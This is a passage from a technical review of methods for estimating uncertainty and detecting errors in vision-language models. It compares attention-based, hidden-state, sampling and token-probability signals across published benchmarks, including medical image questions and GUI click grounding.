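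The extra pass takes little time. On ViLP, LLaVA-1.5-7B took 0.73 seconds per question with VAUQ, 7.05 with semantic entropy and 13.6 with VL-Uncertainty. But VAUQ uses the model's attention weights as well as its token probabilities, so it can't be used with most commercial services.

### VIG-TUQ weights the tokens instead

Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi (2026), in *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation*, use dependence on the image to decide which tokens should count most. Their score, VIG-TUQ, is a weighted sum of token entropies:

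VIG-TUQ = Σ (a × Dₜ + b × Aₜ) × Hₜ

Hₜ is the entropy at token t. Dₜ measures how much the probabilities at that position change when the software removes the image, and Aₜ measures how much attention goes to the image there. The software divides the D and A values by their respective totals over the answer, so each set adds up to 1. The constants a and b set the balance between them.

Suppose a and b are both 1 and the answer is "It is green", with one token per word. "It" and "is" each have a D of 0.1 and an A of 0.2, while "green" has 0.8 and 0.6. The weights are then 0.3, 0.3 and 1.4. If the three entropies are 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0, the score is

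0.3 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 1.4 × 1.0 = 1.46

If the high entropy is at "It" instead, the score falls to 0.47. The plain average is 0.4 in both cases, even though the uncertainty is about the colour only in the first.

This weighting doesn't solve the banana problem. The D values and the A values each add up to 1 across the answer's tokens, so they show which token depends most on the image but not whether the answer as a whole depends on it. For a one-token answer, both values are 1 and the score is a constant times the entropy. It therefore ranks such answers as entropy does, and a confident "yellow" would still look reliable. Hoche and colleagues motivate their method with a similar example, a blue orange that a model calls orange, but the formula would miss that error if the answer were a single confident token.

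VIG-TUQ improved on plain entropy in the paper's tests. The table gives AUROCs averaged over seven models. Kernel language entropy, in the last column, resembles semantic entropy but measures how similar the sampled answers are instead of sorting them into separate groups.

| Dataset | Token entropy | VIG-TUQ | Semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA | 0.627 | 0.653 | 0.664 | 0.690 |
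| VizWiz (photographs by blind people) | 0.650 | 0.679 | 0.649 | 0.682 |
| VQA-RAD (medical scans) | 0.642 | 0.684 | 0.652 | 0.656 |
| AdVQA (deliberately difficult questions) | 0.612 | 0.631 | 0.632 | 0.646 |

VIG-TUQ beat token entropy in all 28 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.001 to 0.067, but it didn't always beat other token scores. For idefics-9B on AdVQA, a simple score based on maximum token probability had an AUROC of 0.665, compared with 0.617 for VIG-TUQ. Claim-conditioned probability, which uses a second model to check whether alternative tokens would change the meaning, tied with VIG-TUQ on the AdVQA average.

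Most of VIG-TUQ's improvement over token entropy came from its attention weights. The part that directly tests dependence on the image, by measuring the effect of removing it, contributed very little. Averaged over the four datasets, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.633. Weighting it only by the effect of removing the image gave 0.634, weighting it only by attention gave 0.656, and using both gave 0.662.

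Hoche and colleagues also used training data to choose a, b and the attention layer separately for each model and dataset. Using one setting per model across datasets lowered the average AUROC only from 0.662 to 0.655, but choosing that setting still requires labelled examples.

### Other tests that change the image

An earlier workshop paper, *Detecting Unreliable Responses in Generative Vision-Language Models via Visual Uncertainty* (2025), describes a more direct test. It removes the part of the image relevant to the question and measures how much the output probabilities change. If they barely change, the answer probably didn't rely on that part of the image, and the method treats it as unreliable. On an adversarial version of OK-VQA with four models, comparing only the first token's probabilities worked about as well as existing probability-based methods, and sometimes better.

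The results for image descriptions are weaker. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) compares signals for detecting words that name objects missing from the picture. On 50 photographs, a score for each token's dependence on the image had an AUROC of 0.588, while token entropy had 0.380 and token probability had 0.401. Both token scores were worse than chance. Reversing the entropy score would give 0.620, but a user wouldn't know in advance to reverse it. Averaging the image score over a whole caption didn't separate captions with invented objects from those without.

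Altering the image has also done little to improve sampling methods. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. VASE, which contrasts answers sampled with the original image and with a noisy copy, had an average AUROC of 0.71 with five samples. Semantic entropy had 0.68 with five and 0.71 with ten. VL-Uncertainty also had 0.71 with ten, while kernel language entropy reached 0.74 without changing the image. Seifi and colleagues didn't test VAUQ, but they note that its published tests cover only short answers and models with up to 13 billion parameters.

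### Using the image is not the same as reading it correctly

If a model reads a 3 on a chart as an 8, its answer depends on the image just as a correct answer would. Masking the digit would probably raise the entropy whether the answer was right or wrong, so VAUQ would lower its uncertainty score for the wrong answer too. Park and colleagues show a case in which LLaVA attends to the right region but still answers incorrectly.

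This objection is especially strong for GUI grounding, which none of these papers tested. A model can rarely guess coordinates from the instruction alone, so wrong clicks usually depend on the screenshot as much as correct clicks do.

Answers can also be right without the image. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, replaced each picture with a random one and checked whether the first token of the answer changed. It stayed the same for 37% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers and 30% of Gemma-3-27B's, and these answers were more accurate than the rest:

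| Model | Accuracy, first token unchanged | Accuracy, first token changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.5% | 65.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 71.1% | 59.0% |

Based on these figures, treating an answer as reliable only if its first token changed would give an AUROC of about 0.46 for Qwen and 0.45 for Gemma, slightly worse than chance. Many of the unchanged answers were to questions whose usual answer happened to be right.

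An unchanged token doesn't prove that the model ignored the picture, though. About 30% of the test questions ask whether an object is present. If a photograph contains no giraffe, a random replacement probably doesn't either, so the correct answer is probably "no" for both.

The errors these methods are meant to catch do exist. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that 7.6% of Qwen's answers were wrong, had a first-token probability above 0.8 and kept the same first token when the picture changed. Given the accuracies above, such answers make up about a quarter of Qwen's errors and about a fifth of Gemma's. Even a perfect detector of image-independent guesses would therefore miss most errors.

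Their own method uses 20,000 labelled examples to train a probe on the model's hidden states to give correct answers more confidence with the real image than with a black one. Its average AUROC over five models was 0.786, compared with 0.766 for a similar probe trained without the black images, so the contrast adds a little information about correctness.

Hoche and colleagues found a similar limit when they compared hidden states with and without the image. In all seven models, removing the image changed these states more for correct answers than for wrong ones. But the gap was generally slightly larger between confident and uncertain answers, so dependence on the image seems to follow confidence more closely than correctness.

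### Checking the answer with an object detector

A separate vision system can check what the picture contains, which a measure of how much the answer depends on the picture can't do. Imran and Lee (2026) tried this in *Predicting When to Trust Vision-Language Models for Spatial Reasoning*, using statements about the relative positions of two objects. An object detector, GroundingDINO, draws a box around each object. Software compares the centres of the boxes to decide whether the first object is left of, right of, above or below the second, then checks whether the model's answer agrees.

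They combined this geometric agreement with three other signals in a model trained on labelled examples. These were each signal's shares of the trained model's feature importance for BLIP-2, an older vision-language model:

| Signal | Share of importance |
|---|---|
| Geometric agreement | 37.5% |
| Separation of the two boxes | 32.7% |
| Detector's confidence | 17.2% |
| BLIP-2's token confidence | 12.7% |

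The combination had an AUROC of 0.674. Leaving out token confidence lowered it only to 0.668, while leaving out geometric agreement lowered it to 0.503. But geometric agreement alone had an AUROC of 0.493, no better than chance, although Imran and Lee conclude that outside verification works better than a model's own confidence. It was useful only in the trained combination, which isn't a training-free signal. The test set was small (312 examples), and the combination's AUROC for CLIP was only 0.583.

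The detector also makes mistakes. In one example, the correct relation was a cat above a toilet, but BLIP-2 answered "left" and the boxes gave "right". The system rejected BLIP-2's wrong answer because it disagreed with the boxes, which were also wrong. In two other examples, BLIP-2 answered correctly but the detector provided no geometric relation.

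## Can attention maps or hidden states show that an answer is right?

How sharply a vision-language model's attention focuses on part of the image hardly predicts whether its answer is right. Hidden states predict correctness much better, though usually only after someone trains a probe on labelled answers. Training-free measures of hidden states also rank answers well, but they don't clearly beat the probabilities of the same sampled answers.

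### Attention, hidden states and the logit lens

The model represents each text token and image patch as a list of numbers, called its hidden state, which it updates in each layer. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers. In each layer, attention weights control how much information flows from every earlier position into the current one. An attention map shows the weights on the image patches, often as a heatmap over the image.

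After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a score for every vocabulary token, and these scores determine the token probabilities. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's hidden state, as if the model ended there. If "yes" scores highest at layer 20 but "no" scores highest at the end, the later layers changed the answer.

### Attention is necessary but uninformative

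Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested whether sharp attention is associated with correct answers in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They averaged the attention from the answer's tokens to each image patch, then measured its spread (the entropy over the patches) and its fragmentation (one less than the number of separate regions formed by the most attended patches).

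Across 3,090 questions, correctness had a correlation of −0.012 with spread and 0.001 with fragmentation. Both confidence intervals include zero and stay within ±0.05. The measures were also at chance on object questions alone, which suggests that the near-zero correlations aren't just the result of pooling tasks whose opposite relationships cancel out.

The models still need the attended patches. Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. (There was no comparison with randomly chosen patches, so part of the drop may come from hiding any 30% of a picture.)

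These results are compatible because attention controls which parts of the image reach the later layers, but many errors arise when those layers interpret them. In one example, LLaVA's attention forms three separate spots on a picture of three baseball players, but the model answers "Four" with a probability of 0.92. Attention was sharp and on the right object in about 15% of the LLaVA errors that Mann and colleagues examined. It was scattered in about 22% of the model's correct answers, mostly to questions about the whole scene, such as whether it is a rainy day. Using sharp attention as the test of a correct answer would therefore misclassify both groups.

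Each layer has many attention heads with separate maps, and averaging them may also discard useful information. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that more attention to the image is associated with errors in some heads and with correct answers in others. The direction also reverses between yes/no questions and image captions. Their detector keeps the heads separate and reaches AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 on yes/no object questions, but it needs labelled examples to learn what each head's pattern means.

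Attention can be a useful signal when it is itself the output, as SafeGround's results for the GUI-Actor models showed.

### Which predictors work without labels?

Mann and colleagues compared their signals on 1,000 questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in a photograph. These are the AUROCs:

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
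| Attention spread and fragmentation | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 | Attention maps |
| Token entropy | 0.502 | 0.521 | 0.508 | Token probabilities |
| Output confidence | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 | Token probabilities |
| Layer margin | 0.722 | 0.701 | 0.634 | The correct answer |
| Hidden-state probe, best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 | Labelled answers for training |
| Agreement over ten samples | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 | Ten sampled runs |

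Agreement is the only signal in the table that clearly beats chance and works without labels.

The layer margin uses the logit lens to score tokens at a given layer. It is the correct answer's score minus the highest score of any other token, so a user can't compute it for a question whose answer is unknown. At the last layer it would predict correctness perfectly by definition, because with greedy decoding and a one-token answer, a positive margin means the model is right. The margin helps researchers see where in the model an answer forms. Users could compute a version that compares the two highest-scoring tokens at an intermediate layer, but that version would need to be tested separately.

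The probe is a small classifier that learns to predict from the hidden state whether an answer is correct. Its results for LLaVA and Qwen2-VL are impressive but are based on few wrong answers. If the test portion was 20% of the 1,000 questions, Qwen2-VL's accuracy of 87.4% implies about 25 wrong answers. The LLaVA result is also hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. Mann and colleagues recommend layer 31 for LLaVA, which is the last layer if they count from zero, but they also report an AUROC of 0.620 for a linear probe on the last layer.

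*HalluWord* (2026) also finds that trained probes can do much better than token log-probabilities. In its test of finding unsupported words in a model's response, token log-probabilities had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.73, while probes trained separately for each model had 0.91 to 0.93.

This can require many labels. In *HARMONY*, Mushtaq, Fabian and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer that combines hidden states, token probabilities and the text of the answer. On A-OKVQA, a set of questions that require reasoning about photographs, it needed about 2,000 labelled examples to match length-normalised probability for LLaVA-13B. With the full training set, it reached an AUROC of 0.837, compared with 0.775 for length-normalised probability. An earlier probe that used only hidden states scored 0.776, so training on labels gave it almost no advantage over length-normalised probability. On VizWiz, where many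 questions can't be answered from the photograph, the same kind of probe scored 0.864, compared with 0.756 for length-normalised probability.

### The strange result for output confidence

Output confidence performs suspiciously poorly in the POPE comparison. When the answer is one token, agreement can only estimate that token's probability, so it shouldn't rank answers much better than the probability does.

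The sampling settings make the gap even stranger. Mann and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and used nucleus sampling, which drops the least likely tokens once the others hold 90% of the probability. If "yes" has at least 90% after the temperature adjustment, every sample is "yes". For a model choosing between two answers, this happens whenever the original probability is above about 0.82:

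9^0.7 / (1 + 9^0.7) ≈ 0.82

Answers with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.99 would therefore both get an agreement of 1. Although agreement does not reflect this difference, it had an AUROC of about 0.8, compared with close to 0.5 for output confidence.

The study probably recorded confidence incorrectly. If a model writes "There is a dog", software can still convert the response to "yes" when it counts agreement, but the recorded probability might belong to another word. Output confidence worked well elsewhere in the same paper. For PaliGemma, its AUROC was 0.892 on VQAv2, a general set of questions about photographs, and 0.859 on TextVQA, which requires reading text in images, compared with 0.795 and 0.806 for the trained probe.

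Temperature is another possible cause. Seifi and colleagues generated short answers at a temperature of 0.1 and found that the highest token entropy in each answer had an AUROC of 0.62. The same measure from an extra run at a temperature of 1 had 0.75, nearly as good as the best sampling method (0.76). Low temperatures push probabilities towards 1. If a token has a probability of 0.9 and its only rival has 0.1, a temperature of 0.1 raises the odds from 9 to 1 to

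9¹⁰ ≈ 3.5 billion to 1

On a yes/no question this doesn't change the order of the answers, but rounding can make many of their scores tie at exactly 1. It isn't clear that these ties occurred in the POPE comparison.

Other results suggest that token probabilities do work on POPE. Wang and colleagues report AUROCs from 0.728 to 0.952 for six models, but their test is easier. They forced each model to answer both "Yes" and "No" to every question, then checked whether the right answers had higher probabilities than the wrong ones. A model that was equally confident in all its own answers would still do well on this test if it was accurate.

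It is possible to correct for this roughly. Let a be the model's accuracy and A the ordinary AUROC for its own answers, and assume that "Yes" and "No" share all the probability. Now compare a right answer to one question with a wrong answer to another. If the model got both questions right, the right answer always has the higher probability. If it got both wrong, the right answer always has the lower one. If it got one right and one wrong, the comparison succeeds with probability A. This gives

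forced AUROC = a² + 2a(1 − a)A

If confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (A = 0.5), the forced AUROC equals the accuracy. The last column gives the value of A calculated from the formula, using the published F1 scores as estimates of accuracy.

| Model | Forced AUROC | Approximate accuracy | Implied ordinary AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.933 | 86% | 0.79 |
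| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.939 | 87% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.952 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.902 | 90% | 0.54 |

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this is nearly the same as the 0.782 that Mann and colleagues found for agreement, as expected if both signals measure the same probability. The low value for Qwen3-VL-8B conflicts with Singal's AUROC of 0.899 for the entropy of its "yes" answers on similar questions. The two signals may not measure the same probability in this model.

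These conversions are rough, because the test may have included more than the first answer token. The entropy before a forced answer is the same whether that answer is "Yes" or "No", so it couldn't separate the two, yet Wang and colleagues report entropy AUROCs of up to 0.82.

### Embedding spread across samples

Hidden states can also measure disagreement without labels. Instead of counting how many sampled answers match, a program can measure how far apart their hidden states lie, so that "car" and "automobile" count as nearly the same answer. EigenScore does this, and *OpenHalDet* (2026) implements it in four steps:

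1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Average the hidden states over each answer's tokens at a chosen layer, which gives one list of numbers per answer.
3. Calculate the covariance matrix of these lists, which describes how they vary together, and add a small constant to its diagonal.
4. Average the logarithms of the matrix's singular values. A higher result means more spread, and so less confidence.

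Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *UMPIRE*, combined a similar measure with the probabilities of the sampled answers. They take the hidden state at the end of each of k answers and scale it to length 1. If G is the matrix of similarities between these states and pᵢ is the probability of answer i, the uncertainty is

V = (1/2k) log det(G + εI) + (α/k) Σ(1 − pᵢ)

The small constant ε prevents taking the logarithm of zero when answers are identical. The weight α balances the two terms, and a simple rule sets it from unlabelled questions.

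For two samples whose hidden states lie at an angle θ, the determinant is approximately sin²θ. The spread term is zero at 90 degrees and (1/4) log 0.25, or about −0.35, at 30 degrees. It becomes strongly negative as the angle approaches zero.

The probability term can be calculated without hidden states. If we add up the values of 1 − pᵢ and divide by k, the result on average equals 1 − Σp², where Σ sums over all possible answers. This is SafeGround's lack of concentration, calculated from probabilities instead of counts.

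These are the average AUROCs for LLaVA-1.5-13B on five sets of image questions, using 50 samples per question:

| Signal | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.677 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 |
| EigenScore | 0.792 |
| UMPIRE | 0.804 |

EigenScore looks much better than the token baseline, but UMPIRE's results are less favourable to hidden states. Over eight datasets, including two with audio and one with video, UMPIRE's hidden-state spread term averaged 0.797 alone, its probability term 0.813 alone, and the two together 0.812. Adding the hidden states therefore didn't improve the ranking, though it slightly reduced the average calibration error, from 0.071 to 0.062.

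EigenScore also seems to reflect mainly the text of the answers. When Lau and colleagues kept the sampled answers fixed but removed the image before recomputing the hidden states, EigenScore's AUROC hardly changed. UMPIRE's fell, presumably because it uses the answers' probabilities, which depend on the image.

UMPIRE performed almost as well with five samples as with 50 on VQAv2. Its AUROC was 0.849 with two samples, 0.867 with five and 0.876 with 50. Five samples took 1.04 seconds per question, compared with 0.23 seconds for one ordinary answer.

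The single-run token scores in this study averaged only about 0.60 on three datasets, but temperature may again explain the low result. The answers were generated at a temperature of 0.01, which turns even a 60–40 split into odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1. If the software read the probabilities at that setting, almost every answer would appear certain. Mushtaq and colleagues found 0.775 for length-normalised probability with a similar LLaVA model, which suggests that the baseline can do much better.

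Chain-of-Embedding, another training-free approach, needs only one run and measures how much the hidden state changes in size and direction from one layer to the next. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (2026) tests it on text models and finds that the patterns for right and wrong statements differ between models and often overlap, so a user without labels wouldn't know which pattern indicates a right answer.

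### Invented objects in captions

Attention looks far more useful for detecting objects that appear in a model's caption but not in the picture. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.766 and 0.757 for its attention score on two LLaVA models, slightly better than an earlier attention measure.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, found that a word's position in the caption, a much simpler signal, does equally well. Models tend to describe large, obvious objects first and make more mistakes later. The table compares position with token entropy and two training-free internal scores. GLSim measures how similar a word's hidden state is to those of the image patches and the end of the prompt, and SVAR adds up the word's attention to the image.

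| Model | Token entropy | GLSim | SVAR | Word position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.734 | 0.835 | 0.811 | 0.834 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.736 | 0.828 | 0.814 | 0.832 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.825 | 0.863 | 0.887 | 0.885 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.685 | 0.647 | 0.793 | 0.739 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.658 | 0.792 | 0.810 | 0.770 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.673 | 0.802 | 0.762 | 0.722 |

Chen and colleagues tested whether the internal scores merely reflected an object's position in the text. They deleted the sentences before the object and recomputed its score, then, as a control, replaced those sentences with uninformative text instead. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for about 93% of the change in SVAR and 67% of the change in GLSim. Replacing the picture with a blank grey image barely affected SVAR's performance, so SVAR hardly depended on the image. When they asked the model to describe the smallest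 objects first, SVAR's performance fell to near chance.

The internal scores' advantage also came from one type of error, invented objects that the model would have named even without the image. Token scores did about as well on errors that depended on the image.

Results for the three newest models in the table are somewhat encouraging, since at least one internal score beats word position by 0.04 to 0.08. But the best score depends on the model, and GLSim is worse than token entropy for Qwen3-VL-8B. *CLOSE* (2026) finds similar reversals. A measure of whether language patterns override the image had an AUROC of 0.72 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.51 for Qwen3-VL-8B, while a measure of how unusual the hidden state is had AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.71, respectively.

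Asking the model whether each object it mentioned was in the picture worked much better in the same study. The probability of "yes" had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95, and adding a score based on hidden states raised them only to between 0.92 and 0.96.

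## When do consistent and confident answers turn out wrong?

Most of these signals measure how settled a model is on its answer, so they can't distinguish a mistake it makes every time from a correct answer. Such mistakes are common enough to matter, especially on tasks where a model is weak, because its confidence often doesn't fall with its accuracy.

### Two similar icons

Suppose a design program has two nearly identical icons. The one at (500, 400) duplicates a layer, and the one at (530, 400) creates a linked copy. A user asks for a linked copy, but the model has learned to associate that phrase with the first icon.

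A model can click the same wrong icon on the full screenshot and on the zoomed crop. The distance between the two clicks, which Kim and Chelikavada use as their confidence signal, is then close to zero, indicating high confidence. If ten more sampled clicks all land on that icon, SafeGround's uncertainty is at its minimum. If the coordinate digits also have probabilities close to 1, PACE gives the click high confidence too. A test of image dependence wouldn't catch the error either, because the model uses the screenshot to find the icon.

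Drawing more samples doesn't help if the model is usually wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works through the case of two possible answers, where the majority answer is almost certain to be wrong, given enough samples, if the model is right less than half the time. If it is right 30% of the time, a majority of three samples is wrong 78% of the time, and a majority of eleven is wrong 92% of the time. Agreement would be only about 0.7 in this case, which gives some warning, but if the model is almost never right, agreement would be close to 1 and give no warning.

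### How often are unanimous answers wrong?

Mann and colleagues studied three open models. When all ten samples agreed, the answer was right 90.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 92.8%), so about one unanimous answer in eleven was wrong. Judging from the width of the interval, there were roughly 660 unanimous answers, about 60 of them wrong.

The model may have assigned only fairly high probability to some of the 60 wrong answers, and the sampling settings could have hidden this by discarding unlikely tokens. Sampling at a temperature of 1 without that cut-off might have produced more varied answers.

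Mann and colleagues also say that sampling partly exposes counting errors. They report that samples often switch between "Four" and "Three" on questions like the one about the baseball players, where LLaVA gave a wrong answer with a token probability of 0.92. This is hard to reconcile with their sampling settings, which would discard every alternative to such a probable token, and is another reason to suspect that the study recorded some probabilities incorrectly.

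Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions without images and kept 99 of them. DeepSeek Flash made nine errors, and for four of them, all three extra samples repeated the wrong answer. The same happened for two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight errors. These counts are small, and three samples are a weak test of consistency, because a model that gives the same wrong answer to a question 70% of the time would repeat it in all three about a third of the time.

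Meyer and colleagues also show that some apparent errors come from the benchmark. Automatic scoring marked 14 of DeepSeek's answers wrong, but after checking them by hand, the team counted four as correct and dropped one disputed question. A correct answer marked wrong looks the same as a confident error, so counts of confident errors from unchecked benchmarks are probably somewhat too high.

### Which signals miss consistent errors?

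Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied these errors more systematically, again in text models. They call an error self-consistent if 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all have the same meaning as the model's ordinary wrong answer. They then tested how well each signal separated correct answers from self-consistent errors and, separately, from errors that varied between samples. These are the average AUROCs over four models and two sets of questions, calculated from their results:

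| Signal | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Trained probe on hidden states | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from its definition, because these errors are the ones with no variation between samples. The drop for token probability is more informative, because it means the models assign almost as much probability to these mistakes as to their correct answers. P(True) declines least among the training-free signals, perhaps because it uses the model's answer to a different question.

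Checking answers against a second model is a more promising way to catch consistent errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. This fits the results for clicks, where comparing Indeed-UI-32B's click with a smaller model's worked better than comparing it with its own first click. But the smaller model came from the same family, and models trained on similar screenshots may share more misunderstandings about icons than the two text models shared about trivia.

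### Medical images

Medical questions are a severe test because a confident error could affect a patient's treatment. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) compared eight signals on 12 vision-language models, using 1,680 multiple-choice questions, 210 for each of eight image types. Each model answered every question ten times for each of up to four orderings of the options, and its most common answer counted as its choice.

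The models did badly, with accuracies between 33.9% and 47.0%. The table gives each signal's AUROC, with averages calculated from the published results:

| Signal | Average over 12 models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen option's letter | 0.622 | 0.491–0.720 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.593 | 0.508–0.658 |
| Sample agreement | 0.592 | 0.508–0.657 |
| Least likely token in the response | 0.592 | 0.490–0.675 |
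| Entropy of the sampled responses' probabilities | 0.588 | 0.481–0.666 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.587 | 0.486–0.663 |
| Variance of the responses' embeddings | 0.577 | 0.516–0.632 |
| Distance of the embeddings from their centre | 0.576 | 0.516–0.636 |

The probability of the option's letter was the best signal, or statistically tied for best, for 11 of the 12 models. This signal excludes the rest of the response, just as coordinate entropy excludes the formatting around a click. But an average AUROC of 0.622 is still weak, and the letter probability was badly calibrated for several models. Medical training didn't help either. The two versions of MedGemma, a model built for medicine, were the worst calibrated overall, and their best AUROCs were only 0.578 and 0.562.

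How well the signals worked depended more on the type of image than on the choice of signal. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the most accurate model, was right on 69.3% of questions about MRI scans, and its signals worked best there. CT scans and X-rays came next, followed by skin images, then retinal photographs and microscopy. The signals did worst on endoscopy and on histopathology (tissue samples under a microscope), where accuracy was 34.2% and 32.3%. No signal had an AUROC clearly above 0.60 on either.

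Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. Suppose every question has four options, and the model either knows the answer or guesses at random. At 32.3% accuracy, about 70% of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. No confidence signal could distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so even a signal that identified every guess would have an AUROC of only 0.65. At 69.3% accuracy, the same signal would reach 0.93.

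Qwen2.5-VL-72B had a calibration error of about 0.40 on endoscopy and histopathology questions, a third of which it answered correctly. If that error is all overconfidence, its average confidence was above 0.7. The model would have been well calibrated if its confidence had fallen whenever it guessed.

AUROC was usually higher for types of image with higher accuracy, but not for every combination of model and signal. Across the eight types of image, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was at least 0.5 for 74 of the 96 combinations, but it was −0.495 for Molmo-7B's letter probability. Each correlation is based on only eight points.

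### When the right answer isn't on the list

Fazla and colleagues also changed the form of the questions. In one version, they kept the right answer and added the option "None of the options is correct". Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 6.8 percentage points, and calibration changed little.

The other version replaced the right answer with the new option, so "none" became correct. Accuracy fell by 12.3 to 32.7 percentage points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from 42.2% to 9.5%, far below random guessing. Average uncertainty rarely rose, and it fell for some combinations of model and signal. A rise could have let a program pass these questions to a doctor. Calibration error increased for all 96 combinations, by up to 0.387.

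This failure could easily occur outside medicine. If a user asks a model to click a button that isn't on the screen, and the model always returns coordinates, it might pick the most similar button with its usual confidence.

The signals did contain some information about which correct answers were fragile. Fazla and colleagues took the questions that a model had answered correctly and tested whether its original uncertainty predicted which answers would become wrong after the change. These are the AUROCs for two models:

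| Model and signal | "None" added | "None" replaces the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, letter probability | 0.798 | 0.648 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, sample agreement | 0.771 | 0.593 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini, letter probability | 0.773 | 0.626 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini, sample agreement | 0.666 | 0.562 |

They conclude that the signals can help developers find fragile answers before deployment, but can't be relied on to catch a model's errors, because the signals work worst where the model is weakest. Their results support this for the models they tested. A much more accurate model might have better signals on the ordinary questions, but accuracy alone wouldn't guarantee that it detects when the right answer is missing.

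### Ambiguous and unfamiliar images

Models often do signal uncertainty when an image is hard to interpret because it is blurred or noisy. In *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, Wang and Nalisnick (2026) tested models on sorting corrupted photographs into ten categories such as cat, dog and automobile. When the prompt allowed the answer "unknown", models gave it more often as the corruption increased, and their accuracy on the remaining images was much higher than without that option.

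They also had each model write 20 captions for each image and measured how much the captions differed in meaning. The captions varied more for heavily corrupted images and for images that the model rejected. A user could therefore check, without labelled examples, whether a model reacts to bad images.

This did not hold for galaxies. Wang and Nalisnick used 5,000 images from Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers classify galaxies by shape. As disagreement among the volunteers rose, the models' accuracy fell, but their captions didn't become more varied, their confidence over repeated answers stayed flat, and letting them answer "unknown" barely helped. Some of the fall in accuracy may come from the labels, which are less reliable when volunteers disagree. Wang and Nalisnick suggest that the models lack the knowledge of galaxies needed to identify an ambiguous one.

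Unfamiliar material can also make a model reject inputs it should classify. In another test, models had to classify 1,000 heart recordings as normal or abnormal and reject 500 drawings of random lines. GPT-4o-mini rejected every drawing, but its precision of 0.360 means it also rejected about 890 of the recordings. Qwen2-7B made almost no mistakes about what to reject, so this ability varies greatly between models.

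Changing the image slightly can expose some errors that repeated sampling misses. In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe a bag that a model calls a "pouch" in every sample. When they altered the image a little, the model's answers varied between "pouch", "bag" and "pocket".

Huy and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-VL's wrong answers to the counterfactual images in ViLP. They used the logit lens on the image tokens to separate images that the model represented with high confidence from the rest. Semantic entropy was high only for the images with uncertain representations. After small changes to the images, semantic entropy became high for the confident group too. This experiment included only wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether correct answers stay stable under the same changes. They do report that their full method, which changes the image but never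 the question, outperforms earlier signals across five models and five datasets.

Small changes to the image, such as a slight crop or a change in brightness, probably wouldn't help with the two icons. If the model associates the wrong picture with "linked copy", it will still do so after these changes.

### Do larger models know when they are wrong?

In their study of 18 vision-language models, Azad and colleagues conclude that larger models are consistently better at quantifying uncertainty, and that "models that know more also know better what they don't know". Their main evidence is the length of the models' prediction sets, or lists of likely options. The table shows averages over six datasets:

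| Model | Accuracy | Average list length |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | 40.0% | 4.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 56.8% | 3.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41.9% | 4.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54.3% | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 43.0% | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 55.5% | 4.1 |

Larger models have shorter lists, but this doesn't show that their confidence signals are better at detecting errors. List length depends heavily on accuracy. A model that is usually wrong needs long lists to include the right answer 90% of the time, however good its confidence signal is.

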